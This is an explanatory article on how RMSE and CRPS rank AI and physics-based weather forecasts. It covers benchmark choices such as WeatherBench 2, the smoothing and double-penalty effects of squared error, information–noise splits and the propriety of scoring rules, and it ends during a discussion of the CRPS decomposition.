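# CRPS and RMSE in Forecast Verification: What They Reward and When Rankings Built on Them Mislead

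## Forecasts, observations and average scores

Forecast verification compares forecasts with what later happened. For quantities that vary along a scale, such as temperature, rainfall or weekly hospital admissions, the two main scores are the root-mean-square error (RMSE) and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). RMSE suits forecasts that give one number, and is the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. CRPS suits forecasts that give probabilities, and measures how far those probabilities lie from the value that occurred. Lower is better for both. Most of the evidence on how they behave comes from weather forecasting, where physics-based models and AI systems are now compared using these scores.

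In a typical comparison, two systems forecast the next day's noon temperature at a thousand places every day for a year, producing 365,000 forecasts each. An evaluator compares each forecast with the recorded temperature, computes an error and averages the errors. If the average is 1.5 degrees for system A and 1.7 for system B, the headline result is that A is 12% better. System B may still have been better in the mountains, in winter or on the forty hottest days, but the average does not show this.

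*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares real forecasts in this way, for the temperature two metres above the ground over all land areas in 2022. For forecasts three days ahead, the average CRPS of Google's AI system WeatherNext 2 was 25% lower than that of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) ensemble, the usual physics-based benchmark. The average CRPS of GenCast, an older Google system, was 17% lower than the ECMWF ensemble's.

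### The parts of a comparison

A single-valued forecast of the temperature in London at noon on a July day gives one number, say 20°C. An ensemble forecast gives several numbers, called members, each from a separate model run, for example 17, 18, 18, 19, 19, 20, 20, 21, 22 and 26°C. Forecasters treat the members as a sample from a predictive distribution, the probabilities that the forecast assigns to all possible temperatures. This distribution can be written as a cumulative distribution function (CDF), which gives, for each temperature, the probability that the outcome is at or below it. Seven of the ten members are at or below 20°C, so the CDF is 0.7 at 20°C, and it is 0.9 at 25°C. The members average exactly 20°C, so publishing only their average gives the same forecast as the single-valued system and omits the one-in-ten chance of 26°C.

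Lead time is the time between when a forecast starts and when it is valid. A forecast that starts at midnight on 16 July for noon on 19 July has a lead time of 84 hours. Wessel and colleagues illustrate their method with this case from the July 2022 heatwave, in which every member of the ECMWF ensemble was below the temperature that London reached.

The temperature London "reached" depends on the verification reference, the data that the evaluator treats as the truth. The reference can be a thermometer at an airport, or it can be an analysis, an estimate of the state of the atmosphere on a regular grid that a weather centre makes by combining observations with a model. A reanalysis is the same kind of estimate made afterwards for past decades; the most widely used is ECMWF's ERA5. If the thermometer reads 23.1°C and the analysis has 22.4°C for the grid box around it, a forecast of 22°C is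 wrong by 1.1 degrees against the thermometer and by 0.4 degrees against the analysis.

An error of one degree is hard to interpret without a baseline. The simplest baseline is climatology, a forecast that uses only the historical record for the place and season. For London at noon on 19 July, it could be the noon temperatures on that date in each of the past thirty years, treated as a thirty-member ensemble. Climatology contains no information about the current weather, so a system that cannot beat it has added no information.

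A good probability forecast needs both calibration and sharpness, and climatology helps to separate the two. Calibration is agreement between the forecast probabilities and how often the events occur. Of all the days with a forecast 30% chance of more than 25°C, about 30% should turn out that warm. Sharpness is how narrow the predictive distributions are, so "between 18 and 22°C" is sharper than "between 10 and 30°C". Climatology tends to be well calibrated but not at all sharp, while it is easy to produce a narrow forecast that is too often wrong. For 2022 land temperatures, Wessel and colleagues found the physics-based ensemble too narrow, mainly on the warm side, with the outcome above all its members far more often than below all of them.

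A skill score turns an average score into a fraction of improvement over a stated baseline:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{average score of the system}}{\text{average score of the baseline}}$$

A temperature forecast with an average error of 1.5 degrees, against 2.0 for climatology, has a skill of 25%. Skill depends on the baseline as well as the system. The 25% for WeatherNext 2 is relative to the raw output of the ECMWF ensemble, but weather services usually correct raw output statistically, using past errors, before issuing it. Wessel and colleagues applied one standard correction, which alone lowered the ensemble's CRPS by 14%. Based on these figures, WeatherNext 2's advantage over the corrected ensemble would be about 13%.

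### The systems

ECMWF's physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), computes the weather forward from the equations of fluid flow. HRES, a single run of the IFS on a grid of about 9 km, was for years the standard baseline for single-valued AI forecasts. The IFS ensemble consists of one unperturbed run, called the control, and 50 members with slightly altered starting states and physics. ECMWF first made HRES identical to the control, then renamed it "ENS control" in an upgrade on 12 May 2026. ECMWF's user guide *Medium Range Ensemble* cautions against treating the control as a definitive answer, because it is one member among the others.

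Three single-valued AI systems of 2022 and 2023 recur in the literature:

- GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, produces a ten-day global forecast in under a minute on one chip.
- Pangu-Weather, from Huawei, chains together networks for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours.
- FuXi, from Fudan University in Shanghai, has separate networks for the early, middle and late parts of a 15-day forecast.

All three learned from ERA5. The AI ensembles came next:

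- GenCast, from Google DeepMind, is a diffusion model: it starts each step from random noise and refines it into a possible weather state.
- AIFS-CRPS, from ECMWF, produces different members by feeding random noise into a network trained on a slightly modified CRPS; its operational form is AIFS ENS.
- WeatherNext 2, which Google released in November 2025, also learns by minimising the CRPS and perturbs the network itself to produce its members.

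Some papers call GenCast WeatherNext Gen or WeatherGen, and some call WeatherNext 2 FGN, the name Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) gave it in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*. AIFS-CRPS and WeatherNext 2 were both trained on very nearly the same score that is used to rank them, which matters when reading their results.

### WeatherBench 2 and the weighting of averages

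WeatherBench 2, a public benchmark with open data, open evaluation code and a results website, compares many of these systems. Researchers at Google and ECMWF modelled it on the routine checks of weather centres (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023, *WeatherBench 2*). They chose 2020 as the test year and scored forecasts that start at 00 and 12 UTC each day. Before scoring, they convert every forecast and reference to a common 1.5-degree grid, so that models are not penalized merely for coarse resolution. The headline scores cover eight quantities, four in the free atmosphere and four at or near the surface. Heights in the atmosphere are given as pressure, in hectopascals (hPa).

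| Quantity | Level | Single-valued forecasts | Ensembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geopotential (roughly, the height of a pressure surface) | 500 hPa, about 5.5 km | RMSE | CRPS |
| Temperature | 850 hPa, about 1.5 km | RMSE | CRPS |
| Specific humidity | 700 hPa, about 3 km | RMSE | CRPS |
| Wind | 850 hPa | RMSE of the wind vector | CRPS of the wind speed |
| Temperature | 2 m | RMSE | CRPS |
| Wind speed | 10 m | RMSE | CRPS |
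| Pressure | mean sea level | RMSE | CRPS |
| Precipitation over 24 hours | surface | SEEPS | CRPS |

SEEPS, the one exception to the pattern, sorts rainfall into dry, light and heavy and scores the category.

Each headline number is an average over some 21 million pairs of forecast and reference: 732 starting times in a leap year, multiplied by about 29,000 grid cells. A plain average would be a poor summary of the globe, because lines of longitude converge towards the poles and the cells there are tiny. Cells poleward of 60 degrees make up a third of such a grid and cover 13% of the Earth's surface. Rasp and colleagues therefore weight each cell by its area. For the row of cells $i$, between a lower latitude $\theta_i^l$ and an upper latitude $\theta_i^u$, with $I$ rows in all, the weight is

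$$w_i = \frac{\sin\theta_i^u - \sin\theta_i^l}{\frac{1}{I}\sum_{j=1}^{I}\left(\sin\theta_j^u - \sin\theta_j^l\right)}$$

The numerator is proportional to the area of the band between the two latitudes, and the denominator makes the weights average to one. A cell at 60 degrees north counts half as much as a cell at the equator, and the belt within 20 degrees of the equator gets about a third of the weight in any global score. The weights depend only on area, so an error over the empty South Pacific counts as much as an equal error over an equal area of Bangladesh.

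The maintainers decline to name a best model in Google Research's *FAQ* for the website, saying that no single metric fits every use.

### Where the contest stands in 2026

AI ensembles now generally beat the IFS ensemble on the standard average scores. Alet and colleagues credit GenCast with being the first to do so clearly. Google reports that GenCast did better on more than 96% of the combinations tested, and that WeatherNext 2 is a further 10–20% better than GenCast. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) reported in *AIFS-CRPS* that ECMWF's AI ensemble outperformed the centre's physics-based one for most variables and lead times. In *Forecast performance 2025*, ECMWF's annual review, Haiden and Chevallier report that the AI systems typically reduced errors by 5–15% in operation, but had larger errors in tropical cyclone intensity because they made the cyclones too weak.

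The newest system is WeatherNext 3, from September 2026. In *WeatherNext 3*, Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) measured a roughly 5% improvement over WeatherNext 2 for the upper-level variables, which they equate with about six hours of extra lead time at equal skill. In a six-week live test, the new system was also about 10% better than the current version of AIFS ENS in the first forecast week. Developers made most of these measurements on their own systems, but Wessel and colleagues, at universities in Leipzig and Exeter, reached the same conclusion for land temperature with systems they had not built.

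The evidence conflicts on one of the exceptions, wind speed at 10 metres. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) reports that the raw IFS ensemble was substantially better than raw AIFS forecasts at every lead time examined, on the CRPS and other measures. But ECMWF's advisory committee, whose views Haiden and Chevallier print, had noted that AIFS leads for this variable, especially over Europe. The two findings can both be right about the forecasts they cover, but neither is enough to establish which system forecasts wind better in general.

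Disagreements like these have largely replaced the question of whether AI forecasts can compete at all. In *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems*, Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) accept that AI systems show very promising skill on simple overall measures, but think researchers are only beginning to understand where and when the forecasts are useful. They add that test periods of one or a few years are short for the atmosphere. Wessel and colleagues attribute many reported failures of AI on extreme heat to comparisons between forecasts with different targets.

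Anyone who produces a headline number has to settle a series of matters first, and competent people settle them differently. WeatherBench 2 and the live test of WeatherNext 3 are both careful evaluations of global forecasts:

| Choice | WeatherBench 2 headline scores | WeatherNext 3 live test |
|---|---|---|
| Score | RMSE for single values, CRPS for ensembles | CRPS |
| Baseline | HRES or the IFS ensemble | mainly AIFS ENS, version 2 |
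| Period | all of 2020 | 1 July to 11 August 2026 |
| Lead times | up to about two weeks | up to 15 days |
| Variables | the eight above | upper-air and surface fields, station measurements, precipitation |
| Grid | 1.5° | 0.25° for upper levels, 0.1° for the surface |
| Reference | mostly ERA5 for AI models, ECMWF's operational analysis for the IFS | each system's own analysis for upper levels; ECMWF's analysis, stations, radar and rain gauges nearer the ground |

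Both evaluations compute the CRPS for rain from untransformed rainfall amounts, give ordinary and extreme days equal weight, and score each place separately in their headline comparisons. An evaluator could instead take logarithms of the rainfall, keep only the temperatures beyond a threshold, or score the total over a river basin. An evaluator must also choose how to summarize a scorecard with hundreds of cells in one sentence, whether by the average margin or by the share of cells in which a system wins.

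## Root-mean-square error and why it favours smooth forecasts

The square root in the RMSE brings the result back to the units of the forecast, such as degrees. Because of the squaring, one error of 4 degrees counts as much as sixteen errors of 1 degree. For forecasts $f_{t,i}$ and outcomes $o_{t,i}$ on $T$ dates at $N$ places, with area weights $w_i$,

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{TN}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,(f_{t,i}-o_{t,i})^2}$$

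This version of RMSE takes the square root last, after averaging the squared errors over places and dates. Rasp and colleagues use it in WeatherBench 2 and note that it matches the definition used by ECMWF and the World Meteorological Organization. The first WeatherBench computed an RMSE for each date and then averaged the results. GraphCast's developers did the same, according to *Validating Deep Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* (2024).

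Two systems with similar errors can swap ranks depending on whether the evaluator takes the square root before or after averaging over days. Suppose system A has an RMSE of 2.0 degrees on each of two days, while system B has 1.0 on the first day and 2.9 on the second. If the evaluator averages the daily RMSEs, B wins with 1.95 against 2.0. If the evaluator averages the squared errors and then takes the root, B loses with 2.17 against 2.0, because its bad day weighs more. Rasp and colleagues compared both versions and found an average difference of less than 2%. A difference that small doesn't matter when one system leads by 10%, but a 1% lead between numbers from two papers may come only from the order of operations.

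### The best forecast under squared error

The ten-member London ensemble had temperatures from 17 to 26°C with an average of 20°C. Suppose that these ten temperatures really are the possible outcomes and equally likely. A forecast of 20°C then has an average squared error of 6, or an RMSE of 2.45 degrees. A forecast of 19°C has an average squared error of 7, and any other number also does worse than 20. The reason is a short piece of algebra. If the outcome $Y$ has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, given everything known when the forecast starts, then a forecast $f$ has the expected squared error

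$$\mathbb{E}\left[(Y-f)^2\right] = \sigma^2 + (\mu - f)^2$$

The forecaster cannot change the first term, and the second is zero only when $f=\mu$. The best forecast under RMSE is therefore the conditional mean, the average of all outcomes still possible.

Now suppose that a weather model simulates the atmosphere perfectly, and that its single run is equally likely to produce any of the ten temperatures. Its forecasts are realistic, but the run and the outcome vary independently around 20°C, so their variances add. The expected squared error is 12 and the RMSE is 3.46°C, 41% higher than for a system that always forecasts the average, 20°C.

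Over many forecasts, the mean squared error (MSE, the RMSE before taking the root) splits into a part from bias and a part from variation:

$$\text{MSE} = (\bar f-\bar o)^2 + s_f^2 + s_o^2 - 2\,r\,s_f\,s_o$$

The first term is the squared difference between the average forecast and the average outcome. In the others, $s_f$ and $s_o$ are the standard deviations of forecasts and outcomes, and $r$ is the correlation between them. A forecaster who has removed the bias and cannot raise $r$ can still choose $s_f$, the amplitude of the forecasts, by stretching or shrinking them towards their average. Setting the derivative with respect to $s_f$ to zero gives $2s_f - 2rs_o = 0$, so the best amplitude is

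$$s_f = r\,s_o$$

Unless a forecast is perfectly correlated with the weather, it must vary less than the weather does to minimise its RMSE. For example, if the height of the 500 hPa surface has a standard deviation of 100 metres and the forecast correlation is 0.6, a forecast with the same standard deviation has an RMSE of 89 metres. Multiplying all its departures from the average by 0.6 lowers the RMSE to 80 metres, an improvement of 11%, although this adds no information to the forecast. The gain is larger when the correlation is lower, so it grows with lead time. At a correlation of 0.5, the full-amplitude forecast is no better than forecasting the average every day.

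### The double penalty

The same arithmetic has an odd effect on localized features, such as storms or rain bands. For example, in a row of ten cells, 10 mm of rain might fall in cell 5 and none elsewhere.

| Forecast | Cell 5 | Cell 6 | Other cells | Sum of squared errors | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full peak, one cell off | 0 | 10 | 0 | 200 | 4.47 |
| No rain at all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 3.16 |
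| Half the peak in both cells | 5 | 5 | 0 | 50 | 2.24 |

The forecast with the right storm one cell away ranks last because it is penalised twice, once for the missing rain in cell 5 and once for the false rain in cell 6. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. A forecast with no storm is penalised only for the missing rain. The size of the displacement doesn't matter, so a peak in cell 10 would also score 4.47. The blurred forecast ranks first. It is the conditional mean for a forecaster who thinks cells 5 and 6 are equally likely to get the storm, even though that forecaster knows that 5 mm will not fall in each.

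RMSE penalises misplacement most heavily for small features, because a given displacement is a larger fraction of their size. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) works this out for a wave of amplitude $A$ with $\ell$ crests around the globe. If the forecast misplaces the wave by an angle $\Delta\theta$, the mean squared error is $A^2[1-\cos(\ell\,\Delta\theta)]$. Leaving the wave out gives an error of $A^2/2$, which is smaller once the displacement exceeds a sixth of a wavelength. A displacement of 50 km is trivial for a planetary wave 8,000 km long, but it is a quarter of a wavelength for a 200 km storm system, where the mean squared error is about 1,300 times as large for the same amplitude.

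Evaluators of physics-based models have long known that the double penalty can make a finer model look worse than a coarse one. It matters more for AI models because many of them were trained to minimise squared error. Such a network lowers its error by weakening features whose position it cannot predict.

### Four forecasts with the same information

Other scores besides RMSE also favour particular kinds of forecast. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a simulation in which every forecaster has the same information. A "weather state" $W$ takes values between 0 and 10, all equally likely. The outcome follows a gamma distribution with shape $\sqrt W$ and a scale equal to $W$ but kept between 1 and 6. This distribution is skewed and has no negative values. Outcomes are larger and more uncertain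 when $W$ is higher.

They built four series of forecasts from 10,000 simulated cases. The first is $W$ itself, and the others are the mean, the median and the 90% quantile of the outcome given $W$ (the value that the outcome stays below nine times in ten). Each series can be converted exactly into any of the others, because all four rise with $W$. They scored the forecasts with RMSE, the mean absolute error (MAE, the average size of the errors) and a quantile loss, which adds 0.9 for each unit a forecast is too low and 0.1 for each unit it is too high.

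| Forecast | Value issued when $W=9$ | RMSE | MAE | Quantile loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state $W$ | 9.0 | 10.00 | 6.21 | 5.27 |
| Conditional mean | 18.0 | **7.58** | 5.09 | 2.58 |
| Conditional median | 16.0 | 7.75 | **5.00** | 3.08 |
| 90% quantile | 31.9 | 12.46 | 9.79 | **1.43** |

Each score has a different winner, and the quantile forecast ranks first on one and last on the other two. The rankings differ because squared error is smallest for the mean, absolute error for the median, and the quantile loss for the quantile, not because some forecasters know more about the weather. A score can therefore rank forecasts fairly only if they were all meant to give the quantity it targets. When Gneiting and colleagues used the same four series to forecast the square of the outcome, the 90% quantile scored best on all three measures, only because its numbers were larger.

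*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) concludes that an evaluator has to announce either the score or the target quantity before the forecasters start. Gneiting and colleagues see a difficulty in comparing AI and physics-based models even when the score is announced, because developers can train an AI model on that score, while a physics-based model produces a possible state of the atmosphere whatever the score is. Their remedy, the potential CRPS, gives all four series the same value of 3.52.

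### Training GraphCast on a different error

If the smoothness of AI forecasts comes from squared error, a different training target should remove it. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025) tried this with GraphCast in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*. They split each weather map into waves of different lengths. For each wavelength, they compared the forecast and true amplitudes and computed the correlation between the forecast and true waves. They also tracked waves of about 400 km while training a coarse version of GraphCast. The ratio of forecast to true amplitude stayed close to the correlation, as expected from the rule $s_f = r\,s_o$. The network first learned to smooth these waves and only then, gradually, to predict part of them.

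For waves of one length, with forecast amplitude $a$, true amplitude $b$ and correlation $r$, the squared error is

$$(a-b)^2 + 2ab\,(1-r)$$

The second term shrinks when $a$ shrinks, so it rewards smoothing. Subich and colleagues replaced $ab$ in that term with the larger of $a^2$ and $b^2$. Weakening a forecast that is already too weak then no longer reduces the second term, and the first term is smallest at the true amplitude. They continued GraphCast's training with this error for about 26 GPU-days, whereas training a comparable model from scratch takes roughly a GPU-year.

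In five-day forecasts, the original GraphCast lost a quarter of the energy in waves of about 1,250 km, and more in shorter ones. Subich and colleagues call this length the model's effective resolution, although its grid is about 28 km. The retrained version had an effective resolution of 160 km. The eightfold difference is only a rough guide, because the retrained model has too much energy below 160 km rather than too little. In the summer of 2022, the original model made tropical cyclones too weak, increasingly so at longer lead times. The retrained one kept them as strong as in ECMWF's initial states and located them as accurately as the original did.

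Subich and colleagues measured RMSE on makeshift ensembles, each consisting of nine forecasts that started 12 hours apart and were valid at the same time. The RMSE of the ensemble mean changed little, while the CRPS improved for most variables. For 500 hPa geopotential five days ahead, the CRPS fell from 84.3 to 80.5 m²/s². Extra training with the old squared error brought it to 82.1, so more than half of that improvement came from training longer. The small change in RMSE needs careful interpretation because averaging nine forecasts smooths them, which hides most of the increase in RMSE that a single sharp forecast would show.

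In a second test, on single forecasts, Dunstan, Strickson and colleagues (2025), in *FastNet*, used nearly the same error to train a model that the UK's Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute had developed. RMSE rose by a few percent, but the forecasts kept much more of their fine structure, and their winds for Hurricane Ian were closer to the reanalysis. When they also trained the model on horizontal gradients and on a different description of wind, the RMSE was again very similar to that of the version trained on squared error.

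The small difference in RMSE is consistent with the algebra. Large waves hold most of the variation in the atmosphere, and models still predict them well a few days ahead, so the amplitude that minimises their RMSE is close to the true one. Short waves are hard to predict but add little to the total variation. A model can therefore lower its RMSE by a few percent by losing nearly all its fine detail, and a developer who looks only at RMSE will prefer the smoother version.

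### Information and noise

Bonavita and Geer, two researchers at ECMWF, have proposed a way to see how much of a difference in RMSE comes from smoothing. In *Forecast verification using Information and Noise* (2025), they start from anomalies, the departures of forecast and outcome from climatology. They split the forecast anomaly into a part that follows the observed anomaly and a remainder that is unrelated to it. If the observed anomalies have the size $s_o$ and the forecast ones the size $s_f$, with correlation $r$, then

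$$\text{information error} = |s_o - r\,s_f|, \qquad \text{noise error} = s_f\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

Information error is the signal missing from the forecast, and noise error is the variation in the forecast that is not part of the signal. Once bias is removed, their squares add up to the mean squared error. In the example with a standard deviation of 100 metres and a correlation of 0.6, the full-amplitude forecast has an information error of 40 metres and a noise error of 80 metres. After damping, the information error is 64 metres and the noise error is 48 metres. The root-mean-square error falls from 89 to 80 metres, but the forecast captures less of the signal.

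Bonavita and Geer applied this to ECMWF's ensemble for October 2023 to January 2024. In ten-day forecasts of northern-hemisphere 500 hPa geopotential, the ensemble mean had a lower error than the unperturbed control run and a higher correlation with the outcome, above 0.7 against about 0.6. It scored better because it had less noise, but its information, the part of the anomaly that follows the observed one, was also smaller, at 549 m²/s² against 626 for the control. Its amplitude was almost exactly what the damping rule gives. Bonavita and Geer conclude in *Separating the signal from the noise* (2026) that a forecast can score better on conventional measures while its fundamental predictive skill falls.

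That conclusion is too strong, because information error depends on amplitude, which anyone can change after the forecast is made. Multiplying the ensemble mean's anomalies by four thirds would bring them to about the size of the control's and raise the information from 549 to about 730, well above the control. Bonavita and Geer treat information error as a measure of how well a forecast system tells different outcomes apart, and they say no later processing can improve that ability. Yet this rescaling improves the measure. Information is an average of products of forecast and observed anomalies, so the ensemble mean's information always equals the average of its members' information. The perturbed members have less information than the control because they start from deliberately altered states.

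The split is still a good check on whether a model won by smoothing. Bonavita and Geer compared GraphCast with ECMWF's physics-based forecasts from March 2024 to February 2025. For 500 hPa geopotential, GraphCast was better on RMSE and information error, by about 12 hours of lead time. For temperature at 2 metres, GraphCast had the lower RMSE, but the physics-based forecasts were equal or better on information error. The same was true for wind at 10 metres and pressure at sea level. Much of GraphCast's RMSE advantage near the ground therefore came from forecasts that varied less.

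The check also helps developers of physics-based models. When ECMWF reduced excessive artificial mixing of air in the stratosphere, RMSE for wind rose in places outside the tropics. Almost all of the increase was noise error from a more variable and more realistic forecast. Judged by RMSE alone, the change would have looked like a mistake there. Seegebrecht, Wahl and colleagues (2026) at the German weather service have begun to compute the same split for each wavelength, as described in *Leveraging scale dependent accuracy measures for a fair comparison*.

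### Accuracy against activity

Forecasters call the size of the forecast anomalies "activity", and they call the choice between a low RMSE and realistic variation the accuracy–activity trade-off. ECMWF used to publish charts from several outside AI models, including FuXi. After day five, FuXi gained much accuracy but lost much activity, until it resembled an ensemble mean. *Accuracy versus activity* (Ben Bouallègue, 2024) explains that ECMWF removed FuXi from the charts because something like an ensemble mean has limited value for users. ECMWF's own single-valued AI model lies between the extremes of this trade-off. In *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues*, the centre attributes the model's smooth fields to training on squared error. It notes that, as a result, a program that finds weather fronts by looking for steep temperature changes will find a shorter total length of front at longer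 lead times.

Smoothness is more likely to change a ranking when the competing forecasts differ more in it. Precipitation is the clearest case of a reversal. In WeatherBench 2, Rasp and colleagues found that HRES was the best model for daily rainfall on SEEPS, a category-based score, and that blurrier forecasts such as the ensemble mean did worse. On RMSE, the order was reversed. This is why rainfall is the one headline variable that WeatherBench 2 does not score with RMSE.

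For most other quantities, smoothing explains part of GraphCast's lead over HRES but not all of it. *GraphCast* (2022) tested this by blurring both models' forecasts with whatever filter gave each the lowest RMSE at each lead time. The gap generally narrowed, but the ranking rarely changed. Among models that are all about equally smooth, smoothness hardly affects the ranking. In *ThousandWorlds* (2026), a benchmark for AI models that imitate climate simulations of planets around other stars, ranking the methods by RMSE gives almost the same order as ranking them by the error measure of Subich and colleagues.

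### When the smooth forecast is the right one

For anyone who needs the mean, a system that lowers its RMSE by smoothing gives a better forecast, and restoring the lost detail would only add errors. If a city's demand for heating rises by the same amount for every degree of cold, the expected demand depends only on the expected temperature, so the utility should use the conditional mean. In the ten-cell example, a reservoir that collects the rain from cells 5 and 6 will receive 10 mm, and the blurred forecast gives exactly that total. Rasp and colleagues accept that good forecasts of average weather are enough for some applications. Bonavita and Geer go further, writing that the total expected error will always be of paramount importance for end users.

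The difficulty is with users whose losses do not grow in proportion. Suppose a drain in cell 5 overflows at 8 mm, and the chance of that is one half. The blurred forecast always has 5 mm there, so it never predicts an overflow. A sharp forecast would warn on some days and not on others, without indicating how likely the overflow is. The operator needs that probability, which a forecast of one rainfall amount per cell does not contain.

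## The continuous ranked probability score and what it rewards

The drain operator's threshold is 8 mm of rain, but a farmer's may be 2 mm and a flood forecaster's 30 mm. A predictive distribution gives the probability of exceeding each threshold, and the CRPS compares the whole distribution with the amount that falls.

The CRPS builds on the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for events that either happen or do not. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the forecast chance that a drain overflows is 90%, the score is 0.01 if it overflows and 0.81 if it doesn't. The CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold.

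The review *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits the score to Matheson and Winkler (1976). In workshop slides from 2004, Gneiting had called its origins "unclear" and listed two later papers beside theirs. Meteorologists took a renewed interest in the score after Hersbach showed in 2000 how to compute it exactly for an ensemble and how to split it into parts. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005; journal publication 2007) placed it in a general theory of scores and suggested it as a standard for forecasts of real-valued quantities.

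### Three forms of one score

For a forecast CDF $F$ and an outcome $y$,

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int\left[F(z)-H_y(z)\right]^2dz$$

The function $H_y(z)$ is 0 for thresholds $z$ below the outcome and 1 for thresholds at or above it. This step function is the CDF that a forecaster who knew the outcome would have issued. The CRPS integrates the squared difference between the forecast CDF and this step over all thresholds. Squared differences in probability have no unit and the thresholds are in degrees or millimetres, so the CRPS has the same unit as the forecast variable.

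Take an ensemble with the members 18, 20 and 23°C and an outcome of 21°C. Each member has a probability of one third.

| Range (°C) | Forecast CDF | Step | Squared gap | Width | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/9 | 2 | 0.222 |
| 20 to 21 | 2/3 | 0 | 4/9 | 1 | 0.444 |
| 21 to 23 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/9 | 2 | 0.222 |

The CRPS is 0.889°C. Half of it comes from the interval between 20 and 21°C, because the forecast gave a two-thirds chance that the temperature would be 20°C or lower.

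The second form uses quantiles instead of thresholds. Laio and Tamea derived it in 2007:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=2\int_0^1\left[H_y(q_\alpha)-\alpha\right](q_\alpha-y)\,d\alpha$$

Here $q_\alpha$ is the forecast's quantile at level $\alpha$, and the expression inside the integral is the quantile loss for that level. The CRPS is twice the average of these losses over all levels. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula with the factor 2. Some other papers and software guides leave it out, and anyone who programs their version gets half the correct score.

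The third form needs only averages of distances:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\mathbb{E}|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$$

$X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution. The first term is the average distance between a draw and the outcome, and the second is half the average distance between two draws. In the example, the members miss the outcome by 3, 1 and 2 degrees, 2 on average. The distances between different members are 2, 5 and 3 degrees. Each counts twice among the nine ordered pairs, and the three pairs of a member with itself add zero, so the average is 20/9. The CRPS is 2 minus 10/9, again 0.889. (The fair CRPS, a version for small ensembles, leaves out the pairs of a member with itself.)

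The choice of form depends on computing time. *Ensemble forecasts*, a guide to the software library scoringrules, notes that the number of steps in the third form grows with the square of the number of ensemble members. An ensemble version of the quantile form requires little more than sorting the members.

If the forecast is a single value $x$, two draws from it are always equal, so the second term is zero and the CRPS is the absolute error, $|x-y|$. The first form gives the same result because the two step functions differ by 1 between $x$ and $y$. Gneiting and Raftery saw this as a direct way to compare single-valued forecasts with probability forecasts. It is a hard test for the single value, though. If the outcome follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 degree, the expected CRPS is 0.56 for a forecast of that distribution, 0.80 for its median alone, and 1.13 for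 one random draw from it.

### Propriety

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the distribution they believe, and strictly proper if any other report makes the expected score worse. Some scores that look reasonable are not proper. Leutbecher (2024), in the ECMWF training slides *Ensemble Verification II*, gives the example of an event with a 40% probability, scored by the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, where lower is better. An honest forecast of 40% has an expected score of 0.48, while a forecast of 0% has 0.40. Forecasters trying to minimize this score would therefore forecast 0% for any event they thought less than 50% likely. Squaring the difference gives the Brier score, under which the honest forecast has an expected score of 0.24 and the 0% forecast still has 0.40.

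The CRPS is proper because the Brier score is. Let $G$ be the true CDF of the outcome. At a threshold $z$, the expected Brier score is $G(z)[1-G(z)]+[F(z)-G(z)]^2$, and integrating over all thresholds gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\text{CRPS}(F,Y)=\int G(z)\left[1-G(z)\right]dz+\int\left[F(z)-G(z)\right]^2dz$$

This has the same structure as the expected squared error of a single-valued forecast. The forecaster cannot change the first term, and the second term is zero only if $F=G$. Minimizing the expected CRPS therefore requires the right distribution, whereas the right mean is enough to minimize expected squared error.

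The equation also shows that narrowing a forecast lowers the expected CRPS only as far as the forecaster's information supports it. The first term is smaller when the true distribution, given what the forecaster knows, is narrower. Suppose noon temperatures in July vary around their long-term average with a standard deviation of 3 degrees. A forecaster who knows nothing about today's weather can issue this climatology and expect a CRPS of 1.69. A forecaster whose information narrows the possibilities to a standard deviation of 1 degree can expect 0.56. If the uninformed forecaster issues a forecast with the same 1-degree standard deviation, centred on the long-term average, the expected score is 1.96, worse than plain climatology. Gneiting and Raftery describe the goal of probability forecasting as the greatest sharpness subject to calibration.

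Without the subtracted term in the third form of the CRPS, the score would be the average distance between the members and the outcome, and a forecaster would do best by putting every member at the median. Gneiting and Raftery point out the same fault in a score based on the average squared distance between draws and outcome, for which the best strategy is to issue the mean as if it were certain.

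Gneiting and Raftery also warn that skill scores are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper, because the baseline's score in the denominator depends on the same outcomes. Murphy showed in 1973 that, for the Brier score, the possible gain from forecasting dishonestly becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows, and they think similar arguments may apply to other scores. A skill score computed over a whole year and the whole globe should therefore be safe, but one computed from a dozen storms may not be.

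### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

An average CRPS doesn't show whether a system lost because its probabilities were wrong or because it could not tell one day from another. A decomposition separates the two:

$$\text{CRPS}=\text{reliability}-\text{resolution}+\text{uncertainty}$$

To compute the parts, an evaluator scores three sets of forecasts on the same outcomes: the original forecasts, a recalibrated version of them, and a constant forecast that always gives the overall distribution of the outcomes.

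- Reliability is how much the recalibration lowers the score. Despite the name, a low value is good, and some papers call it miscalibration.
- Resolution is how much the recalibrated forecasts improve on the constant one. A high value is good.
- Uncertainty is the score of the constant forecast. It measures how variable the outcomes were and is the same for every system.
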